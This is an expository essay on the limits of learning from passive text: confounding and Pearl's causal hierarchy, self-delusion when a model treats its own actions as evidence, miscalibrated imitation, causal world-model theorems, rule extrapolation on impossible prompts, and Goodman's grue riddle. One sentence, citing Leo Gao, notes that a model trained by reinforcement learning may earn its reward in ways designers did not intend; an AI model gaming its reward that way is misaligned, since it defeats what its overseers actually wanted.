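Two processes can give the same probabilities to every sequence but respond differently when a person interferes. Confusing them doesn't make a forecaster's predictions any worse, but it can lead someone deciding what to do to make a much worse choice.

Suppose a hospital records, for each patient with a certain illness, whether the doctors gave a treatment and whether the patient died. Half of the patients have a severe form of the illness, which the doctors recognize but don't write down. They treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The treatment lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones.

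As the records accumulate, the death rates in them converge on

treated: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37

untreated: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

A sequence model with unlimited records will predict exactly these rates, and they are correct for patients whose doctors decide in the usual way. But they wrongly suggest that the treatment increases deaths. If the hospital treated everyone, 25% of patients would die (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1), compared with 40% if it treated no one. Under the current practice 30.5% die, so a manager who abolished the treatment because treated patients die more often would raise the death rate by almost ten percentage points.

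Severity influences both the treatment and the outcome, and statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(treated) for an intervention that gives everyone the treatment, as opposed to the observation that someone received it. With z for the unrecorded severity, the two death rates are

P(death | treated) = Σ P(death | treated, z) × P(z | treated)

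P(death | do(treated)) = Σ P(death | treated, z) × P(z)

Both lines average over the hidden variable. The first averages over the patients the doctors chose to treat, 90% of whom are severe cases, and the second averages over all patients in the hospital, 50% of whom are severe cases.

The records alone barely narrow down the second figure. Half of the patients received the treatment, and 37% of those died. Nobody knows how many of the other half would have died with it, so the death rate if the hospital treated everyone could be anything from 18.5% to 68.5%. If it treated no one, the rate could be anything from 12% to 62%. More records of the same kind would give more precise endpoints for these ranges but wouldn't make the ranges narrower.

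At a second hospital, the disease might not have severe and mild forms. The doctors there toss a fair coin to decide whom to treat, and the treatment raises the death rate from 24% to 37%. The two hospitals' records follow the same distribution, but the second hospital would be right to stop the treatment.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that this situation is the normal one. The paper describes a process by a structural causal model, which consists of hidden background variables with a probability distribution, plus a function for each recorded variable that sets its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged.

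A complete model of this kind can be used to answer questions in three layers, which Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means working out how likely one thing is, given an observation of another. Doing means predicting what would happen under an intervention. Imagining means working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

In one of their examples, a harmful drug looks beneficial in the records. Among patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of the others. But doctors mostly gave it to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example develops only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The survival rate would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were.

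The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any structural causal model, some questions in one layer can't be answered from knowledge of the layer below. "Almost any" means the same as "generically" did for hidden Markov models. Exceptions exist but have measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution over models is zero.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that nature's mechanisms come from a smooth distribution, which a skeptic might doubt. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is small in a topological sense. Going from observations to the effects of interventions doesn't depend on the smoothness assumption either, because Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every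 model there is another with the same observed distribution but different effects of interventions.

They prove this by constructing the rival. If the recorded variables are related, the rival can have a single hidden variable that sets all of them, so that intervening on one leaves the rest unchanged. If they are unrelated, the rival can contain an effect that never shows in the records. Suppose half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. The treatment could still save a quarter of all patients if those patients never take it. Giving it to everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

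Even a perfect experiment can't answer every question about what would have happened under a different action. Suppose that half of the patients recover in both arms of a large randomized trial. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. If a patient took the treatment and died, she would have died without it in the first case but recovered without it in the second.

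The theorem puts no limit on which rivals are allowed, so a researcher who can rule some of them out may still be able to draw causal conclusions. For example, if the hospital recorded severity and nothing else influenced both treatment and death, the second formula would give the correct 25% from ordinary records. But the records alone can't establish that nothing else influenced both. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

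### Mistaking a choice for evidence

The hospital's records can mislead a person even if the model trained on them never acts. Another problem arises when a model does act, because its actions become part of the context for its next prediction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem self-delusion and states that it is unrelated to observational confounding.

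In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records contain her choice and the result, but not what she knew. A model trained on them correctly learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it copies her frequencies and so picks a box at random. Because a prize follows every choice in the records, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 1/2.

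A hidden variable influences both the choice and the result here, much as severity did in the hospital. The hospital records left the mechanism undetermined, but Ortega and colleagues give their model the full and correct probabilities for the prize's location, the choice and the result. Their model goes wrong because it treats a random choice as evidence about the prize's location, as if the informed demonstrator had made it. This causes an error only when a real box determines the result. If the model generated the choice and then the result itself, its imaginary records would have exactly the right distribution.

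The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Let a be the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are

P(location | a, o) ∝ P(location) × P(a | location) × P(o | location, a)

P(location | do(a), o) ∝ P(location) × P(o | location, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The second line drops the factor P(a | location), which measures how strongly the demonstrator's choice points to the location. The model can then learn from the results of its actions but not from the actions.

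Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A demonstrator who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates her without this knowledge, and counts its own pulls as evidence, multiplies the odds in favor of an arm by 6 every time it pulls it. A failure to pay out should divide those odds by 3, so they still double after a loss. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times in twenty rounds and collected five rewards. When it treated its pulls as interventions instead of evidence, it tried more arms early on and mostly pulled the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the odds calculation explains why the first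 method can lead the model to settle on a wrong arm.

Applying the remedy requires knowing the causal structure. Suppose the organizer waits for the player to pick a box and then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same as before, and a player who picks at random would be right to expect the prize.

For a language model, actions and observations are both words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the context for the model's next words. In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author. Ortega and colleagues note that this matters less when the rest of the context already reveals what the writer would have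 known, because the guess then adds little information and the two ways of updating give nearly the same result.

### Learning from the consequences

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that doesn't require the model to calculate with interventions explicitly. The model first predicts the demonstrator's action and then takes its own action, which goes into the history. The demonstrator reveals what she would have done, and the log loss applies to the probability the model gave her action. Because the model's own actions carry no information about the hidden variable in this setting, it learns not to rely on them.

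The method needs a demonstrator who is present and knows the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved for a fixed archive of demonstrations, and they stress that a lack of data isn't the cause. If the model picks box 1 in a training round where the recorded demonstrator picked box 2, the record doesn't show what was in box 1. Substituting a record in which the demonstrator picked box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 in that round. Even an archive that contains every possible sequence has the same defect.

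Douglas and colleagues show that a model doesn't need the demonstrator if it sees the consequences of its own attempts. They tested this with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the secret code were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The demonstrators always knew the code. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the ten fixed positions but not the other five, and it learned that a padlock opens once a player has set the last switches.

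The researchers then let the model play, marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and trained it further on these attempts. They measured delusion by the KL divergence between the model's predictions about whether the lock had opened and the true probabilities. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, as expected, since training cannot reveal a code that changes every game. The demonstrations were still very useful, because a model that learned only from random play reached an accuracy of about 0.05%.

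Retraining a model on its own output can also make matters worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text becomes part of its next training set, the new training will confirm its delusions. The padlock attempts were different because each came with a true result from outside the model, which unchecked text about Maxwell lacks.

The same paper describes a related problem in which the hidden variable is the player's skill. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, these players win a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart in a later round. Two thirds of winning games therefore begin with a heart. A model asked to generate a winning game will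 begin with a heart two thirds of the time, although if it began with a diamond it would choose diamonds in the other two rounds and win.

Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this gradually. The probability that it begins with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining approaches the best possible play in any finite game of this general kind, provided the initial model gives every action some probability. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the further training that turns language models into assistants has similar benefits, but their experiments cover only small models and artificial games.

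### Imitating a better-informed writer

Self-delusion requires a model to read its own output, but a model can also go wrong on the first word it writes by imitating someone who knows more than it does. The researcher Leo Gao describes this in the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to match people's recorded actions, and next-token training on text is a large-scale version of it.

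Suppose a doctor writes letters to patients after looking at their X-rays, and the training data contains only the letters. In 70% of them she writes that the wrist is broken, and in the rest that it is not. She never writes that she is unsure. A model with perfect log loss will generate both kinds of letter in the same proportions, and with the same confidence as the doctor, without having seen any X-rays. This is because its predictions average over the hidden variable, which here is whether the wrist is broken. Sampling from that average gives the same result as guessing the hidden fact, with the right probabilities, and then writing as if one had observed it.

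The model's probabilities are calibrated, but Gao objects to the confidence expressed in the letters. The doctor had the X-ray to justify that confidence, and the model does not. A person without the X-ray would ask for it, but the model's letters never do, because the doctor's never did.

People could try to supply everything the writer knew, but Gao points out that much of it is implicit, and that an omission produces no warning. The model just fills the gap with a guess. The model may also lack the writer's skills. If she is better than the model at mental arithmetic, a model that copies how rarely she uses a calculator will use one too little. When the model has more information than the writer, it makes the opposite error and collects information that it then doesn't use.

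Reinforcement learning trains a model on a numerical reward for what it does, so it rewards the model for asking when asking improves the result. Gao sees this as a partial remedy, because a model may get the reward in ways its designers did not intend.

More recent work tries to remove at least some of the error from a fixed archive. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hidden variable. In its example, airline staff know the seasonal demand when they set profit margins, but the archive omits it. Operating costs, which the staff don't know at the time, also affect the final prices. Seasonal demand is worth inferring because it partly explains the staff's decisions, but a good imitator should not copy the cost fluctuations, which are noise.

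A model trained by behavior cloning to match recorded prices learns the staff's policy plus the predictable part of the noise, because recent prices partly predict the current noise. Unlimited data doesn't remove this bias. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the intended action and that its influence ends after a known number of steps, k. The history up to k steps ago then doesn't help predict the current noise. Across all the situations that could follow from that history, the noise averages to zero, so the average recorded action equals the average action under the right policy. Their algorithm searches for a policy that satisfies this equation.

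They tested it on simulated ticket sales and on three simulated walking robots, with 20,000 recorded steps for each. In ticket sales, behavior cloning earned little more than a random policy, and the new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage over an earlier method that corrects only for the noise nearly disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because a history that old contains little information about current demand.

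Their guarantee bounds how far the imitator falls behind the expert. One term in the bound shrinks as learning improves, and the other depends on what the history fails to reveal about the expert's private knowledge. More demonstrations don't reduce the second term, so the bound allows a gap even with unlimited data. Researchers also generally can't confirm the assumed value of k from the archive, and Shao and colleagues warn against using the method where noise isn't additive, as is typical in healthcare.

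### Agents that must encode a causal model

Even if good predictions don't require the right causal model, adapting to enough changes in the environment does. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large set of interventions. An investigator can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its success, and the model is exact if the decisions are optimal.

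Suppose, for example, that an agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses whether the next harbor report will begin with "rain" or "dry". Someone forces the sky to be dark with probability m, and otherwise makes the editor print "dry" whatever the reporter wrote. The agent knows this rule and the value of m. If the reporter looks at the sky, "rain" appears with probability 0.9m, so the best guess switches from "dry" to "rain" when m passes 5/9, or about 0.56. If the reporter tosses a weighted coin, the probability is 0.7m and the switch comes at 5/7, or about 0.71. Both reporters fit the archive equally well, but we can distinguish them by the value of m at which a successful agent changes its bet.

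In the general proof, Richens and Everitt find many such switching points and calculate the causal model from them. The proof works for all environments except a set of measure zero. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions under these changes.

The theorem requires the agent to do well under every mixture of interventions in a given set, even interventions on variables that it cannot observe. It also covers only decisions that don't influence the payoff by changing the environment, such as a bet on the weather but not a medical treatment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that, according to its title, extends the theorem to decisions that do influence the payoff this way.

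Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act on their environment over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action never changes. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

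√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it often fails. The proof again uses the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can bet either that an action will produce a certain result at most k times in a hundred attempts or that it will do so more often. The value of k at which the agent switches bets gives a rough estimate of the result's probability.

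The bound is relatively loose for very improbable transitions, so an agent may know little about them and still qualify. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. Such an agent's choice of one action over another shows which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. A 2026 paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, claims to extend the work to agents that see only part of the state.

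Low log loss on text does not establish the premises of either theorem. Training on a fixed archive rewards good predictions under one set of conditions and does not require the model to perform well after an intervention or to reach a goal. The first theorem even implies that passive training is not enough in some cases. A learner that has only the records of treatments and deaths cannot choose well in both hospitals, because the records are the same but the right decisions are opposite. An agent that did choose well in both must have had other information about which hospital it was in.

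### Text that reports experiments

Large collections of text also contain information about the results of actions. Medical journals describe randomized trials, repair manuals describe what happens after someone replaces a part, and people often write about what they tried and how it turned out. Suppose the archive includes a report of a trial at the first hospital in which a coin toss decided who received the treatment. In that trial, 25% of treated patients died, compared with 40% of the others. A reader of that report can advise the hospital correctly.

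This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which is about learning the effects of a treatment from observations of treatments and deaths. A model only observes the words of a trial report, but those words carry information about an intervention. In the terms of Bareinboim and colleagues, an archive with such reports includes knowledge from the layer of doing, so answers from that layer no longer have to come from seeing alone. The harbor editor provided the same kind of evidence by printing "rain" after a coin toss and marking those reports.

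Reports from people who guessed can also help with self-delusion. Players who don't know where the prize is find a frog half the time. If the archive includes their reports, a model can predict the result correctly when its context makes clear that the player is guessing, because a guess is no evidence about the prize's location. The model would still predict incorrectly if its context looked like a record of the informed demonstrator.

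The same condition applies to the hospital example. After an ordinary case record that mentions the treatment, the right prediction is a 37% chance of death, because 37% of such records end in death. After a question about how many patients would die if everyone were treated, an informed writer would cite the trial and answer 25%. To achieve low loss on data that contains both kinds of text, a model has to get both right, but a user who phrases a policy question like a case record may get the wrong figure.

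Experiments also cover only the interventions that somebody tried and wrote about. Applying the trial's results at another hospital requires assuming that the treatment works the same way there, and applying them to a double dose requires a further assumption about how the effect changes with the dose. A text may give good reasons for such assumptions, as a pharmacology textbook does. If no text does, more ordinary case records will not supply those reasons.

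## Contexts that never occur in the data

Suppose no doctor in the hospital's records ever gave a double dose. If someone adds "double dose" to a patient's record, a model trained on those records will still return a probability of death, because it returns probabilities after any context. But the records don't determine what that probability should be.

The reason is that the KL divergence weights each context by how often the observed law P produces it:

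KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(context) × KL(P(next | context) ‖ Q(next | context))

A context with probability zero, such as the eclipse in the harbor town, adds nothing to the loss, and P doesn't define a correct prediction for it. So two models that agree on every context P produces have the same loss on the training data and on any amount of new data from the same source, even if they disagree on every other context.

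### Breaking one rule of two

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested what a trained network does in such contexts. They used an artificial language with two rules. Each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b, as in "ab" or "aaabbb". The prompt "abaa" breaks the order rule, so no string in the language begins with it. A model can still follow the counting rule by adding two b's. Reizinger and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for following one rule after the prompt has broken the other.

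In one experiment, researchers trained small Transformers on all 128 strings in the language that are at most 256 letters long, so there were no more strings of that length to collect. They then tested the models on the 251 eight-letter prompts, out of 256 possible, that cannot begin a string in the language. On average over 20 training runs, the models gave completions with equal counts of the two letters for 43.7% of these prompts, with single runs ranging from 33.9% to 62.9%.

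Two further groups of models received extra training on completions of impossible prompts. One group saw helpful completions, which made the counts equal, and the other saw adversarial ones, which left one letter too many. The extra penalty applied only to the completions, so the models did not learn to expect the prompts. The helpful examples raised the average score to 83%, and the adversarial ones lowered the score to 0% in every run. Yet the losses on ordinary strings were almost the same: 0.0199 with helpful examples, 0.0223 with adversarial ones and 0.0215 with neither.

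Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero because untrained networks scored zero. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), much the same group, later calculated in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* that a model choosing every symbol at random would score 15.4%. A model that ended every string immediately would score 27.5% without having learned to count, because 69 of the 251 prompts already contain four of each letter. The trained Transformers scored higher, at 43.7%, but the margin is much smaller than a comparison with zero suggests.

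### When every context is possible

Real text includes typing errors, quoted nonsense and random strings, so few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. If every sequence has some probability, only one set of next-token predictions brings the KL divergence to zero. Unlimited data could then determine the correct predictions in every context, but in practice training only approaches the minimum.

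Reizinger and colleagues introduce a weaker notion for this case, ε-non-identifiability. A property of P is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution Q with KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε lacks the property. The small number ε represents how close training gets to the minimum.

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", a model may infer that the next answer should be a nationality. Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for a certain mixture of hidden Markov models, a perfect predictor gives the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect predictor may still give a wrong answer. For every ε above zero and every sufficiently large number of examples n, some distribution is within ε of the true distribution but assigns a wrong answer a higher probability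 than the right one after n examples.

The proof builds Qₙ by copying P and changing only the final answer after prompts with n examples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1, Qₙ gives both about 0.45, with the runner-up ahead by a small amount δ. In these contexts, the change costs at most log(2/(1 − δ)), or slightly more than 1 bit. But the contexts are very rare. A separator has to follow each example at exactly the right position, and the proof assumes conditions under which each separator multiplies the probability by at most some constant c below 1. So

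KL(P ‖ Qₙ) ≤ log(2/(1 − δ)) × cⁿ

If c is 1/2, twenty examples bring the bound down to about a millionth of a bit.

The proposition uses a different Qₙ for each n, but a single model can also fail on all long prompts. Changing the answers for every n from 20 upward only doubles the bound for Q₂₀, because 1/2²⁰ + 1/2²¹ + … equals 1/2¹⁹. It matters more whether the prompt or the divergence is chosen first. For any one prompt with a positive probability and a clear best answer, a small enough divergence guarantees that the model prefers that answer. But the proposition shows that no single level of divergence is small enough for prompts of every length.

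It also shows only that such models exist, not that training would find one. The model would have to count the examples and give wrong answers in exactly those cases. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that even small Transformers with a loss somewhat above the minimum can learn in context, which suggests that training favors models with this ability for reasons other than the loss.

The paper adds that two networks can make identical predictions in every context and still respond differently to further training, because their parameters differ. It cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models with the same loss before further training differed by 10% in accuracy on a new task afterward.

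### The same test with other networks

Mészáros and colleagues repeated the experiment with six languages, each defined by two rules, and five kinds of network: the Transformer, a simple linear model, and three designs that keep a running memory of the input (the LSTM, its recent extension xLSTM, and Mamba). One of the new languages consists of b's followed by an even number of a's. Its impossible prompts begin with an a, and the rule that can still be followed is that the number of a's must be even.

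| Network | Equal counts: possible prompts | Equal counts: impossible prompts | Even number of a's: possible prompts | Even number of a's: impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 65.7% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| xLSTM | 100% | 43.8% | 83.3% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba | 100% | 29.6% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Linear | 20.0% | 27.5% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Random symbols | 10.5% | 15.4% | 47.3% | 50.0% |

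The Transformer scored 65.7%, well above the earlier 43.7%. The later study used seven layers instead of five and reported the highest accuracies it found, which may explain the difference.

On the equal-counts language, the Transformer extrapolated best even though its test loss was slightly higher than the other three successful networks' (0.022 against 0.019). Mamba did little better than the linear model, which scored 27.5% by ending every string immediately. The Transformer failed on the other language because it had not reliably learned the rule it was supposed to extrapolate. It scored far below chance even on possible prompts, yet its average loss was only slightly higher than the LSTM's (0.039 against 0.037).

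The ranking also depends on how the models produce text. These scores come from always choosing the most probable next symbol. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled symbols from the models' probabilities, the LSTM scored highest overall.

Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025), in which the researchers look back on this work, calls comparing models by test loss "nearly meaningless". That is right for impossible prompts, about which the loss contains no information, but too strong in general, because a lower loss still means better average predictions in the contexts that occur.

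### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general version of this problem, which he called the new riddle of induction, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He picked a future time t and defined an object as "grue" if it is either examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Since they were all examined before t, they have all been grue too. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis implies that emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second implies that they are blue. The riddle is why anyone should expect those emeralds to be green.

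Under Goodman's definition, all emeralds are grue if the ones examined before time t are green and the rest are blue. No emerald has to change color, though popular versions often have emeralds turn from green to blue at t.

The string experiment has the same structure. Call a string "grequal" if it has equal counts of a and b and no a after a b, or unequal counts and at least one a after a b. Every training string has equal counts and is also grequal. Given "abaa", a model that learned "all strings have equal counts" would add two b's, while one that learned "all strings are grequal" would leave the counts unequal. The adversarial examples taught models to behave roughly like the second model, with almost no effect on the loss.

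A trained model can be in a worse position than Goodman's observer, who eventually reaches time t and sees an emerald that refutes one of the hypotheses. *Law without law* (2017) discusses a similar riddle, in which the answer to a yes-or-no question flips after a very large number of observations N. It notes that the relevant convergence theorem covers only what happens once there are enough observations, so it can't rule out a flip that is still to come. A learner that continues past N will see whether the answer flips. But if a source never produces "abaa", no amount of data from it will distinguish hypotheses that differ only in that context.

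Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. He thought "green" is suitable for new predictions because people have used it in many past ones, while they have used "grue" in hardly any. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls this answer somewhat pessimistic, since the record of past use might reflect "an arbitrary historical contingency". The paper also discusses an evolutionary explanation, that people notice green because recognizing green things helped their ancestors survive. But before t, an animal that sorted things by whether they were grue would have sorted them exactly as an animal that used green did, so the survival of either is no evidence for one concept over the other.

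Entrenchment could still help explain what large language models do. Human writing is full of generalizations about green things, and a model trained on it may learn to use the same categories. A small Transformer trained only on a's and b's has no such generalizations to learn from.

Another common answer is that "all emeralds are green" is simpler because it needs no date, whereas "all emeralds are grue" means that emeralds are green if examined before t and otherwise blue. Goodman replied that which hypothesis needs a date depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and otherwise green. As the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". For this person, the hypothesis that all emeralds are green needs a date.

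*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) responds that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect wrong predictions. That is reasonable advice for anyone who knows which concepts fit the world, but a learner doesn't know which ones fit a context that has never occurred in its data.

A physicist can make any theory look simple by defining a new quantity Ξ so that the single equation Ξ = 0 expresses all the theory's laws, as Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. Scorzato proposes comparing theories only in terms of quantities that people can measure directly. A direct measurement gives a central value with one unbroken range of error around it, and he argues that artificial quantities such as Ξ generally can't meet this condition. If he is right, a theory's simplicity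 doesn't depend only on the vocabulary used to state it. But Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose theories. He explicitly does not try to show that the simpler theory is more likely to make correct predictions, which is what someone who wants assurance about untested contexts needs. He also notes that no solution to the riddle has become widely accepted in 70 years.

### A prior that data cannot correct

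Solomonoff's ideal learner also measures simplicity in a particular language. For ordinary prediction this is a temporary handicap, because enough data will overcome a poor choice of language. Mészáros and colleagues show that it is permanent for impossible prompts. They adapt Solomonoff's method to a learner that first sees a training set and then receives a prompt. Each hypothesis i is a complete list of next-token predictions, including predictions for contexts that never occur. The learner averages over them:

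P(next | prompt, data) = Σ weight(i | data) × Pᵢ(next | prompt)

As with the one-coin and two-coin machines, data can't change the relative weights of two hypotheses that differ only on impossible prompts. The weights didn't affect predictions for the machines, but here they determine how the learner completes an impossible prompt. If the grequal rule takes 10 more bits to write down than the equal-counts rule, the learner favors equal counts by about 1,000 to 1. If the rules were written in a programming language with a short command for "grequal", the learner could favor the grequal rule just as strongly, and no string the process can generate would count against that rule.

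In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proposes another ideal learner for collections of separate sequences and proves that its average excess error approaches zero as the collection grows. But the average is over sequences from the true source, so the result is no more informative about prompts the source never produces.

### What inductive bias explains

The Transformers showed rule extrapolation even though the loss doesn't favor it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, which they compare to "a prior distribution over models".

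This explanation must be at least partly right, because the training strings and the loss were compatible with scores from 0% to 100%, so something else made the ordinary Transformers score around 43.7%. It also fits the finding that different networks trained on the same strings extrapolate to different degrees. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) measures such inductive biases directly in other trained networks.

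But the term names a cause without describing it. Nobody derived the 43.7% figure, or the ranking of the networks, from a theory of the networks' biases. Mészáros and colleagues offer a partial explanation. During training, their Transformer first gave high probability to strings in the right order, and later narrowed these to strings with equal counts. They see this as a preference for simple rules, because correct order is easier to produce than equal counts. Such a preference explains which rule the network learned first better than it explains the extrapolation, since a network that learns to count within correctly ordered strings could easily stop counting when the order is wrong.

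A preference for simplicity can also produce the wrong answer. Suppose a network has to say whether two switches are both on, but the first switch is on in every training example. "Copy the second switch" fits all the data and is simpler than the true rule, but it gives the wrong answer when the first switch is off and the second is on. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work finding that Transformers often fit a simple function of this kind on logical tasks. Ma and colleagues changed the bias by adding a mask that limits which parts of the input the network can combine. The mask was often enough to produce near-perfect results on unseen inputs in tasks with yes-or-no variables. They could also build a similar bias into the network's starting values, but only the mask reliably preserved it during training.

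Their result is good evidence that bias controls extrapolation and that designers can change that bias. It also shows that a designer needs to know whether a mask suits the true rule, because the training data can't confirm it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the same point about networks with built-in equations or repeating patterns. The built-in structure improves predictions when it matches the process behind the data and makes them worse when it doesn't.

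Some apparent successes of inductive bias depend on evidence in the data. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small Transformers on a grid of cells that update by the XOR rule. With two inputs, XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Gray never showed the models the output for one combination of inputs. Guessing from similar known cases would give the wrong answer, because changing any single input of XOR reverses its output. A two-layer model could still recover the missing output, which refutes the claim that Transformers can only interpolate between examples. But the missing output affected later states of the grid, which the models did have to predict, so a wrong guess raised the loss. The context therefore had nonzero probability, although the models never saw its output directly.

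For some impossible prompts, the right answer is unclear. The definition of the equal-counts language doesn't imply that a string that breaks the order rule will still follow the counting rule. Mészáros and colleagues say that rule extrapolation seems rational, or at least desirable, but that they had no reason to call it so, which is why they turned to Solomonoff. To give the question a definite answer, they imagine that one person has a text generator, another tampers with its text to create an impossible prompt, and a third has to predict how the generator will continue. There is then a right answer, but it depends on how the generator responds to the tampering, which can't always be inferred from strings it produced without interference.

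The question of what the hospital's double dose would do has a right answer of this kind, since the dose would harm or help patients at some definite rate. An inductive bias might lead a model to assume that doubling the dose doubles the effect, a dangerous assumption for many drugs. Adding data about the missing context is a more direct approach, as the experiment with helpful examples suggests. Even with those examples, the average score was 83%, and the researchers could write them only because they had already decided which completions were right.

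## Regularities that appear only in very large samples

A source that never produces "abaa" gives no evidence about how to continue it. Any sequence the source does produce, however rarely, will appear in a large enough sample, and the size needed depends mainly on how rare the sequence is.

### Sample sizes for rare events

Suppose the harbor reporter mentions a waterspout on one morning in 10,000, independently of other mornings. If an event has frequency p, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is

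(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The chance of missing the event is 37% with 1/p samples and 5% with 3/p samples. A 95% chance of seeing the waterspout at least once therefore takes about 30,000 reports, or 82 years of morning reports.

If N independent reports contain no waterspout, the frequency of waterspouts is probably below 3/N. The reports provide little basis for distinguishing between frequencies below that limit, including zero.

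One sighting is seldom enough to learn a pattern. A pattern with probability p appears an average of pN times in N samples, typically give or take about √(pN), so estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes around 100 sightings, or 100/p samples. The harbor archive would need to cover 2,700 years to provide that many. Real text is also less informative than independent samples, because writers copy each other. If mentions of an event come in batches of ten, a 95% chance of seeing at least one batch takes 30/p samples.

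### How little the loss registers

Suppose a rule matters once in a billion tokens, and a model that hasn't learned it incurs 5 extra bits of log loss each time. Its average loss is then higher by 5 billionths of a bit per token. If the loss varies by about 3 bits from one token to the next, the average over a billion test tokens has a random error of roughly 3/√10⁹, or 0.0001 bits, which is about 20,000 times the effect of the rule. Comparing two models on the same tokens removes much of this noise, but the rule would matter on only about one token in a test of that size. This is a practical case of ε-non-identifiability, since a model can come extremely close to the minimum loss without having learned the rule.

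An ideal learner could still pick up the rule fairly quickly. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe and saves 5 bits per use, the savings match the length of its description after 20 uses, or about 20 billion tokens. A neural network doesn't add up these savings. Each use of the rule shifts the network's weights slightly, and training on the billion or so tokens before the next use may undo the shift.

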